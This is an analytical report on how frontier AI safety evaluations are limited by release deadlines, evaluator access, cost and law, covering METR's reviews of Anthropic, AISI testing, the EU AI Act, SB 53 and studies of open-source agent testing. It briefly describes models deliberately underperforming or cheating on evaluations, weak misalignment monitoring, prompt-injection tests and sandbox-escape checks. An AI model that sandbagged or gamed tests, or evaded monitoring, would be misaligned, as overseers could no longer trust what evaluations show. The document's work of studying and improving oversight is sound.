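*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed in the documents it filed before going public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, although it had not observed the doubling in its current models.

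One day before that last filing, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents, doesn't accept the system card's account, and titled part of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

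The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. No benchmark could have settled that comparison in time, because a new trend becomes clear in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is finished. More money would make the scores for existing models more precise, but showing a new trend also requires scores from models that don't exist yet.

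The line between meeting the threshold and missing it is also not very sharp. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean an annual improvement of about 76 times, compared with 81 times for a factor of two. Uncertainty about how to measure progress could easily be larger than that difference.

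Forecasts let a company act before the evidence is complete, which is sensible when the evidence always arrives late. But outsiders can't check these forecasts. Anthropic withheld forecasts for its future models from the public version of METR's assessment to avoid helping competitors. It also didn't identify the models in its filing or say when it expects them.

Meeting the threshold didn't block a release either. Once it is met, the policy calls for detailed logs of AI development, ambitious security research and systematic checks of the models' behavior, with published reports on progress. These commitments are substantial, but none requires Anthropic to stop training or withdraw a model. Stopping would also hurt the company commercially. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose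 to its rivals otherwise. The threshold therefore describes something Anthropic is trying to achieve.

### Release dates and the time left for testing

Companies skip some tests only because they chose a release date that left no time for them. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report of 10 April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. Five days later, OpenAI published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which emphasized automated evaluations that could keep up with more frequent releases, alongside continued expert studies.

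Automation can replace some slow manual work, but it can't shorten every study, so a shorter testing period isn't necessarily harmless. With enough computers and an existing environment, a week is long enough to run PaperBench or many attempts at one of AISI's cyber ranges, but much too short for a long laboratory trial. A shorter testing period therefore removes human studies first and automated ones last, regardless of what each would have revealed. The length of a trial is a practical constraint, but the company decides on commercial grounds how long to wait for it.

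Georgetown Law also notes that OpenAI launched two products in early 2025, Deep Research and GPT-4.1, before publishing safety reports on them. OpenAI may have finished the tests before launch and taken longer to write them up, but users and outside experts had no way to know that on launch day.

In 2024, Anthropic's policy required new evaluations every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late and says it used the extra days to get better performance out of the model, which made the results more trustworthy. It then extended the interval to six months so that its staff wouldn't have to rush. This is reasonable if the problem is the quality of the evaluations, but it also allows twice as much time for a model to change between them.

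Some of Anthropic's evaluations in that period also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. Step-by-step reasoning costs very little, so price can't explain its omission. Anthropic thought the missing techniques were unlikely to have made the model look much less capable than it was.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, has made the most direct complaint about deadlines. He resigned after three and a half years at the company and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued that going straight from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and called for the kind of rigor that nuclear plants require.

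He also criticizes OpenAI's general method of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that their scale grows as the systems become more capable. The GPT-4o update fits this description, because OpenAI found the problem only after the public release, though within days.

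OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Around the same time, it delayed the release of a model over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). One delayed launch is consistent with a hurried culture, but it shows that OpenAI can move a date when it is worried enough. That makes it harder to treat the launch date as a fixed limit when a slow evaluation doesn't get run. Robinson knew the process well, but press accounts of his essay don't identify a particular evaluation that OpenAI skipped for lack of time.

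## What outside evaluators and regulators can get run

An independent tester could in principle run the studies that a company skips before a release. But the company decides whether the tester gets access to the model, to which version, and for how long. Outsiders therefore face the same kinds of limits on time, money and access as the company's own staff, and the limits are usually tighter.

### What an evaluator needs

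Anyone can pay to test a released model through its public interface, which is enough to run a question set or a small agent test. An evaluation that could inform a release decision needs more than the public interface.

| If the evaluator lacks | These tests become impossible |
|---|---|
| Access before release | Any test whose result could change the launch |
| High rate limits | Large agent suites, and the thousands of repeats that reveal rare failures |
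| A version without safeguards | Tests of what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals |
| Reasoning traces | Direct checks on whether the model failed on purpose |
| Internal data | Estimates of how the company uses the model and how fast its research is moving |
| Time | Human studies and long rounds of expert red teaming |
| Money | Repeated runs, and some expensive benchmarks altogether |

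A rate limit, which caps how many tokens a customer can use per minute, can keep an outside evaluator from finishing a full test suite in the time available. A suite of 71 of AISI's hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 17.75 billion tokens. At two million tokens a minute, that would take more than six days of continuous running. An evaluator with five days of access would have to allow fewer tokens per attempt, which tends to make a model look less capable than it is.

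Safeguards also limit evaluations, because when a model refuses a task, evaluators can't tell whether it could have done it. AISI therefore tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains. Testing a model without these safeguards is also more dangerous, as AISI's July incident showed.

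Reasoning traces, the text a model generates as it works through a task, can help evaluators tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or deliberate underperformance. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to read through the model's traces. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Neither step required a new test, but both depended on OpenAI's cooperation. By early 2026, METR had obtained internal models with raw reasoning traces from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from agents that the companies use themselves.

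### What METR learned from a private report

METR's work on Anthropic shows most clearly how much outside evaluation depends on access. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined that argument using only the internal version of the report. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part, but it did neither and obtained only minor changes.

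The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Access to this one document, without access to any models, was enough to change their assessment.

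METR had objected to an Anthropic report before. In its May review, METR (2026) judged that the February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. An outside review can evidently change what a company writes about its models, but this doesn't show that it can change whether the company releases them.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

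The second investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was much more thorough. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews.

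What Anthropic gave METR included measures of progress at different stages of training, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's list, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic could still decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and didn't get to. This was therefore more an examination of records and people than a test.

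METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

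Access affected these conclusions in at least two places. First, scores for unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump, with the Mythos models, instead of a lasting change of pace. Second, the public version of the August risk report put the speedup below a factor of two, but the private version, as Brinsa quotes it, adds that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a reader of the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

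METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup are also missing. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project and had to rely on the public version. Outsiders can therefore dispute the 1.9 figure but can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

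The November team lost most of its evidence even though it controlled its own conclusions, while the October reviewers lost nothing despite working under a possible veto. This is probably because the November team had seen more that a competitor would want. If so, deeper access will keep improving METR's judgment but won't do much to help others check it.

Neither review could have held back the models it discussed. METR published the reviews 97 and 113 days after 15 July, when Anthropic had newer models. According to its list of 2026 work, METR also tests some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model's developer still decides whether to release it.

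### Is METR independent enough?

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a longer-lasting arrangement that gives a METR team access much like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

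In September, when Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, Gyges had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR refuses cash from those companies but accepts free tokens worth a great deal. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

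The last point seems the most serious, and the November assessment gives an example. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, and METR couldn't insist. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions, and that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period.

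On the other hand, METR did publish findings that contradicted Anthropic's public position. An evaluator that only wanted to keep its host happy is unlikely to have written, as METR did, that the threshold might have been met in July. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold five days after METR published, but it would be too generous to credit METR with the announcement, since the company had already warned investors that this might be imminent.

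### AISI's place in the release process

As a government body, AISI doesn't rely on developers for funding, but it does rely on their goodwill for access to their models. It tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and no British law requires a company to submit a model or wait for the result before releasing it.

There is no fixed testing period. When AISI and its American counterpart reported on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, they called the findings preliminary because they had worked for a limited time with finite resources. AISI sometimes gets much more access than ordinary customers do. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given AISI's testers non-public details of its safeguards and versions of its models without those safeguards. It said the testers had submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes.

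A developer may therefore delay or change a launch because of AISI's findings, but AISI can't order it to. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, during a two-month pause in AISI's riskiest cyber tests, which supports this reading. AISI could still have run safer tests on the model during the pause.

### What the law requires

Legal duties could make up for this weak position. Two sets are now in force, and they work in different ways.

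| Provision | What it requires | How authorities enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | An evaluation, including documented adversarial testing | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | An evaluation with adequate access, time and resources, usually including one by outsiders | Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission monitors those who sign |
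| California's SB 53, safety framework | Disclosure, and compliance with what the developer has published | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, report at launch | Disclosure of risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them | The same |
| SB 53, internal use | Regular summaries of risk assessments for the state's Office of Emergency Services | The same |

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The code adds details that the article leaves out. Evaluation teams should have suitable access to the model, enough computing power for long runs and reruns, engineering support, and enough time. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of the time needed for most risks and methods. METR had half that time for its supplementary tests of Claude Mythos 5.1.

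Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The second exception could apply often, because few organizations do this work. Signatories should also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its reasoning traces, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This covers much of what an evaluator needs, but it applies after the model is released.

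The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the Act, it can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and call on the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer that refuses. No other outside body described here can compel a test. However, the Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a launch, so these powers mostly apply after a model is released.

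SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining, among other things, how they assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how they use third parties. When they launch a new model of this size, they must summarize their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators took part. A developer could lawfully report that outside evaluators took no part, as long as its framework hadn't promised otherwise.

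SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable without prescribing a test. If a developer commits in its framework to an uplift study before each release, skipping the study is a violation. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the penalties are small for the industry. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover would be €600 million.

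A company may also make promises that neither law requires. Anthropic has signed what it calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### Whether mandates favor tests that are easy to document

One worry is that such laws favor evaluations that are easy to report. A compliance officer can easily fill in a launch report with a dated score on 500 questions and a one-paragraph description of the method. It is harder to report a red-teamer's unease about a model, or a finding that depends on trade secrets. A company with a fixed budget might therefore spend it on the evaluations that are easier to report.

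METR's November assessment lends this some support, even though no law required it. The public case rests on a benchmark index because Anthropic allowed METR to publish that part, and it leaves out the evidence METR considered more informative. Evaluators are thus already under pressure to use what they can document, and a disclosure law could add to it.

The EU code does call for open-ended testing to find unexpected behavior, so a developer can't choose only tidy tests. Its listed methods include red teaming and human uplift studies. It also requires developers to try seriously to bring out what the model can do, which makes it harder to pass off a thin test as adequate. More generally, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods yet exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that nobody can develop safety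 standards from opaque judgment. On this view, documentation gradually turns a vague worry into a test that others can repeat and criticize.

The objection therefore seems stronger against SB 53, which leaves the choice of tests to the developer, than against the EU code. Even under SB 53, a developer that reports only question sets reveals that it ran nothing better. Whether embarrassment then leads developers to run more tests will depend on who reads the reports. Comparing what developers ran before and after the duties took effect could settle the question.

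### Who can afford to check

A legal right to access a model doesn't cover the cost of running evaluations on it. Cottier estimates that thorough and timely evaluation may cost millions of dollars a year, a small sum for a large developer but more than most university groups can afford. EvalEval's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* concludes that academics, safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before technical ability, so evaluation may be left to the companies that build the models. Running PaperBench three times on each of six models, a plausible design for a published study, would cost more than $150,000.

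The accounting's warning that one GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's yearly travel budget refers to the most expensive run on record, and a typical run costs far less. The warning also doesn't fit every safety institute, since AISI had the means to spend months building a cyber range. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, according to its funding update. For METR, access is clearly scarcer than money. A good university could have funded the roughly 27 person-weeks of staff time that METR's November assessment took, but it couldn't have bought the data.

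The funding that outside evaluators depend on can also compromise their independence. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. The link is indirect, running through a program at the RAND Corporation, and Gyges can't show that anyone intended it.

### Sharing the results instead of repeating them

The cheapest available remedy is to stop paying for the same run several times. In an example from the EvalEval accounting, a developer pays for a set of runs, an academic group pays to reproduce part of it, and an auditor and a journalist each pay again. If the developer published the complete logs in a common format, the others could spend their money on new questions. The coalition's Every Eval Ever project provides such a format, with tools that convert the output of common testing software.

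Logs also show faults that a single score hides. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original TAU-bench airline tasks. In a results table, that score would look like modest ability, but anyone who opened the logs would see that the agent had done nothing. Liu also used published logs to find that HAL had double-counted costs.

The accounting probably overstates the savings from sharing results. It claims that using each expensive result for two groups instead of one would save more than every method of shortening tests combined. Sharing a result between two groups halves the cost per group, but Ndzomga's filter already cuts agent tests by a factor of two or more, so sharing would at best match it there. The claim is more convincing for benchmarks that require training models from scratch, because nobody has found a general way to shorten them.

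Safety evaluations are also the hardest kind to share. A transcript of a successful attack on a company network is useful to attackers, and published prompts can end up in the next model's training data. A repository open only to vetted evaluators would reduce both risks, but its users would still have to trust that a developer had uploaded all its runs and not only the favorable ones. It also couldn't include runs of a model that its developer hasn't yet let anyone test.

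A proposal in *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* deals better with the question of trust. Companies would hand their private evaluations to third-party organizations, which would run them on many developers' models and publish the results while keeping the questions secret. The proposal is modeled on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997 with manufacturers taking part voluntarily. The comparison is encouraging for voluntary schemes, but a crash tester can buy a car from a dealer if the manufacturer won't cooperate. Evaluators can't get an unreleased model that way, so to test one they would still need either the developer's consent or a law that gives them access.

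## Whether cheap checks crowd out meaningful ones

Disclosure laws might push companies toward evaluations that are easy to report. A broader claim is that cheap checks crowd out more informative ones wherever the two compete, in companies and open-source projects alike. There are three explanations for what people see when they make this claim:

- Displacement: cheap checks use up money and staff time that would otherwise have gone to costly evaluations.
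- Substitution: someone accepts a cheap score as the answer to a question that only a costly evaluation could settle.
- Other causes: costly evaluations are missing for reasons that have nothing to do with cheap checks, such as a missing key, a missing method or a lack of interest.

Only displacement and substitution count as crowding out, and either can happen without the other. A rich company might skip a laboratory study because a multiple-choice test looked reassuring, even though it could easily have paid for both, which would be substitution without displacement. Displacement without substitution might occur in a small project whose developers know that their unit tests reveal little about how their agent behaves but have no hours left for anything else.

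Counting tests can't separate these explanations, because each of them leads to many cheap checks and few costly ones. Other evidence could.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | A team adds cheap checks, its budget stays the same, and it runs fewer costly evaluations | The team adds cheap checks and runs as many costly evaluations as before |
| Substitution | Reports or minutes that give a cheap score as the reason for skipping a study | The study goes ahead whatever the cheap score |
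| Other causes | Costly evaluations are just as rare where cheap checks are rare, and developers give unrelated reasons | Costly evaluations return when a team drops cheap checks |

Comparisons between teams can mislead because a rich team can afford more of everything. Teams that run many cheap evaluations may also run many expensive ones, even if each team gives up some of one kind to run more of the other. The best evidence would be records of one team's spending over several years and of the evaluations it considered and dropped. None of the available studies has such records.

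### A model of measured and unmeasured work

The standard economic model of displacement comes from *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). An employee divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Paying for the measured task makes the employee work harder on it but may draw effort away from the rest. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity.

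Suppose a safety team puts effort *c* into cheap checks and effort *d* into deep studies. The work is a burden on the team, and the burden grows faster than the effort:

*burden = ½c² + ½d² + k × c × d*

The number *k* describes how the tasks affect each other. It is positive if they compete, for instance because the same three engineers do both, and negative if work on one makes the other easier.

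Suppose the team cares about its work and gets 6 points of satisfaction from each unit of effort on either task. It adds effort to each task until the burden of one more unit equals the 6 points gained. With *k* = 0.5, that means *c* + 0.5*d* = 6 and *d* + 0.5*c* = 6, so the team puts 4 units into each task.

Now management starts to reward checks, which it can count, with 3 extra points per unit. It doesn't reward deep studies, because it can't easily tell a good one from a bad one. The first equation becomes *c* + 0.5*d* = 9, and the team moves to 8 units of checks and 2 units of deep studies. If a unit of checks is worth 1 to the company and a unit of deep study is worth 3, the value of the team's work falls from 16 to 14, even though the team does twice as many checks.

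The result depends heavily on *k*.

| How the tasks interact | Checks, before and after the reward | Deep studies, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (*k* = 0.5) | 4 → 8 | 4 → 2 |
| They don't affect each other (*k* = 0) | 6 → 9 | 6 → 6 |
| They help each other (*k* = −0.5) | 12 → 16 | 12 → 14 |

In the last row, rewarding the cheap checks produces more deep studies. This could happen if the team builds a sandbox, a logging system and a grader for its quick checks and then reuses them in longer evaluations. (The starting levels differ because tasks that help each other are less of a burden to begin with.)

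Displacing deep studies can also increase the total value of a team's work. If a unit of deep study were worth only 1.5, the reward in the first row would raise that total from 10 to 11, even though it would halve the number of deep studies. So someone who objects to cheap checks has to show both that they displace other work and that the lost work was worth more.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use their model to explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. In the example with *k* = 0.5 and the higher value for deep studies, the company does best by offering no reward for checks. Another remedy is to give the tasks to different people. A company whose software engineers write the automatic tests while outside biologists run the laboratory trials has already largely separated the tasks, so its *k* may be close to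 zero. Displacement is more likely in a project where two or three maintainers do everything.

### What open-source agent projects contain

Open-source projects are the easiest to study because anyone can read their tests. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 agent projects on GitHub, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). To qualify, a project had to let a model take actions such as running commands, editing files or controlling a browser.

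| Kind of test | Projects that contain it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 (87.3%) | A file operation returns the right result |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) | A browser agent can't open a prohibited site |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-like material | 78 (49.7%) | An agent chooses the expected sequence of tools |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak, adversarial or red-team tests | 8 (5.1%) | An agent that runs scheduled tools faces planted instructions |

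Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, file or message that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. A project can appear in several rows. The definitions of the last two rows overlap, so a reviewer could reasonably have placed some tests differently.

The reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings, tests and CI workflows, and had to cite something in the repository for every label. Automated searches and language-model summaries turned up candidates, which people then checked. The reviewers developed the categories during the review and settled disagreements by discussion, so Dai and colleagues didn't calculate how often two people working separately would assign the same label.

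The counts record what a repository contains, not whether a test runs, how often it runs or whether a failure blocks anything. A test that CI skips by default counts as much as one that every pull request must pass, so the share of projects in which a safety test can stop a change is probably well below 60.5%, though the study can't show how far below. The counts also leave out red teaming that companies do in private.

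Some of the rarest tests are cheap to run, although the fall from 87.3% to 5.1% looks like easy tests crowding out hard ones. In oh-my-claudecode, one of the eight projects, these tests check that a fixed set of instructions always comes first in the prompt for a subagent (an agent that another agent starts), and that the software rejects file paths containing certain tricks. Ordinary code can check both in a fraction of a second without a model, so cost can't explain why so few projects have tests like these.

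The tests were also mostly missing where the reviewers saw the most need for them. They found 45 projects in which untrusted text could plausibly influence a later action. Of the projects with this problem, 97.8% had no prompt-injection or adversarial tests. If that percentage refers to the same 45 projects, only one had any.

### Where the testing effort goes

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, come closer to measuring how developers divide their effort. They collected about 127,000 test functions from 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built with them, then classified a sample of 759 by hand.

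Tests of tools, data handling and similar components made up about 30% of the framework sample and 39% of the application sample. Only about 5% in each sample tested the part of the agent that contains the model, and about 1% tested prompts. DeepEval, which uses a model judge to grade an agent's answers, appeared in about 1% of the application tests and none of the framework tests. By contrast, an earlier study of older machine-learning projects found that 24% to 30% of tests targeted the model. Hasan and colleagues conclude that developers put their limited effort into the parts they can control.

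This is the best evidence for displacement in open-source projects, but a share can fall without anyone dropping a test. If a project with 100 tests, 25 of them on the model, adds 400 tests for its new tools, the model's share falls from 25% to 5%. Agents have many more tools than older machine-learning software, so some of the shift was bound to happen. Developers of older projects also usually trained their own models and had to test them, whereas most agent developers rent a model that another company has already evaluated.

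Hasan and colleagues first selected 1,144 applications that had at least two contributors and regular activity. Only 439 had two or more test files. The search relied on a naming convention and would have missed some tests, but it suggests that about three in five active projects had little or no testing of any kind. In those projects, simple checks can't have displaced more demanding ones, because there were hardly any simple checks.

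The tests that do exist also miss a lot of code. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured test coverage in ten widely used agents, including OpenHands, OpenClaw and Browser Use. On average, the tests ran 49.5% of an agent's lines of code (line coverage) and tried 36.8% of the possible outcomes at its decision points (branch coverage). Each agent had at least 10,000 stars and a test suite that the researchers could run, so less prominent projects may well do worse.

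Some untested code hardly matters, so Xiong and colleagues looked separately at code that depends on what the model returns, such as the code that reads a requested command and allows or blocks it. Coverage of this code was similar, at 44.3% of lines and 41.2% of branches. They also planted small faults in it, one at a time, and reran the tests. On average, the tests caught about a third of the faults. They missed some because they never ran the faulty code, and others because they ran it without detecting that its behavior had changed.

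These tests need few resources, since they can use a mock model and run in CI. If developers were putting so much effort into them that none was left for more demanding tests, the simple tests would probably be more thorough than this. General neglect fits the coverage figures better. The same thing seems to be taking time away from both deep evaluations and simple tests in these projects, most likely work on new features.

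The shortage is avoidable. The tests of Kimi Code, a coding agent, covered 92.8% of the lines that depend on the model's output and caught 70.9% of the planted faults. Its developers had built reusable testing tools, including fake models that produce realistic sequences of replies, so each new test took less work to write. At the low end, RD-Agent's tests covered 5.4% of those lines and caught 3.6% of the planted faults.

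Neglect and displacement can occur together, because a developer with two hours a month for testing may spend both hours on unit tests. But such a developer wouldn't run a $5,000 evaluation even without the unit tests. Displacement is therefore possible in small projects, but there is no good evidence that it happens often. It is an even weaker explanation at the largest developers, where evaluation costs little compared with training and different specialists often do the cheap and the expensive work. Those companies could, however, run short of attention from the few people who understand both.

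### Why developers leave evaluations out

Developers' reasons for not running some tests could show whether cheap tests contribute to their absence. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits who work on model development, evaluation or governance.

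The review covers seven social impacts, including bias, privacy, environmental effects and the working conditions of people who label data. It leaves out dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, which companies may handle differently. Reviewers scored each report from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for a result with enough detail to interpret. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that gap arises because Reuel and colleagues found many of the outside studies by searching for these topics. The scores also measure only what developers disclosed, and a company may run a test without publishing it.

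Crowding out does not easily explain the decline in environmental reporting. If cost determined what developers reported, this information should have been among the last they dropped, because a company can estimate the electricity used to train a model from records it already has, for far less than an agent evaluation costs. Yet the average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The first figure comes from only four models, but the wider trend is also downward.

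One interviewee gave a simpler explanation, that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies didn't want to look bad. Another said their company played down bias because of the political climate, and that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others mentioned a lack of good methods, the time needed to design new ones, and a shortage of research staff.

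Only the staff shortage comes close to displacement, and the interviewee who mentioned it didn't say that cheap tests were using up people's time. The interviews do hint that developers pay more attention to what is easy to measure. Developers reported on sensitive content, such as hate speech, more consistently than on the other topics, and one interviewee said it was easier to define and measure. But another said companies worry about toxic output because it can damage their reputation, and the interviews can't show how much each reason matters.

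Ten interviews are too few to show how common any of these reasons is, and interviewees may have favored the ones that sound better, such as "we had no good method" over "we didn't want to know." But some of the reasons they gave reflect badly on their own companies, which makes their accounts more believable.

Technical obstacles account for more of the missing tests. Huo and colleagues cite research in which only about 7% to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects covered areas such as security, performance or resilience. This is consistent with the 60.5% of projects that have security or safety tests, because a project needs only one such test to count. Huo and colleagues attribute the low share to three difficulties. Developers find it hard to construct attacks systematically, their frameworks rarely let them simulate a failed service or a tool that times out, and they have no accepted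 standard for when they have tested enough.

Missing methods, lack of interest, lack of model access, private data and late model snapshots are better-supported explanations for most of the gaps than crowding out by cheap checks. These problems also affect cheap tests, such as the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked in 2025. Cutting its cheap checks in half would not give a team a method for measuring the effects of bias, an interest in publishing its electricity use or, in many projects, access to the model.

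### The case for cheap checks

A check that needs few resources can still be meaningful. Suppose a code change breaks the sandbox that stops a coding agent from writing outside its own folder. A direct test tries to write to a forbidden folder and fails if the write succeeds. Like the earlier test with the password file, it needs no model and catches the fault every time.

A team could also try to find the fault by watching the agent work. If the agent attempts a forbidden write in 2% of rollouts, 100 rollouts at $5 each cost $500 and have a 13% chance of including no attempt. The cheap test is better evidence about the sandbox. Only the rollouts can show how often the agent tries to get out, but that matters less if the sandbox works.

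Xiong and colleagues found that developers tested this kind of protection most thoroughly. In a sample of 700 decision points in code that handles model output, tests tried every outcome for 50% of the policy checks, which decide whether an action is allowed, compared with 14% of the decision points in code that coordinates the agent's work. The 50% figure is rough because the sample included only 30 policy checks. But it suggests that developers do write tests that take few resources for things that matter, and that about half of the policy checks still lack complete tests.

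More cheap tests would also find more faults. Xiong and colleagues built a program that writes tests for code handling a model's output, and ran it on the latest versions of the ten agents. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper appeared. Not all of these bugs affect safety, but a team that stopped writing cheap tests to save money for behavioral evaluations would leave many faults in place. Some would spoil those evaluations, for instance by discarding a tool call the agent had made correctly.

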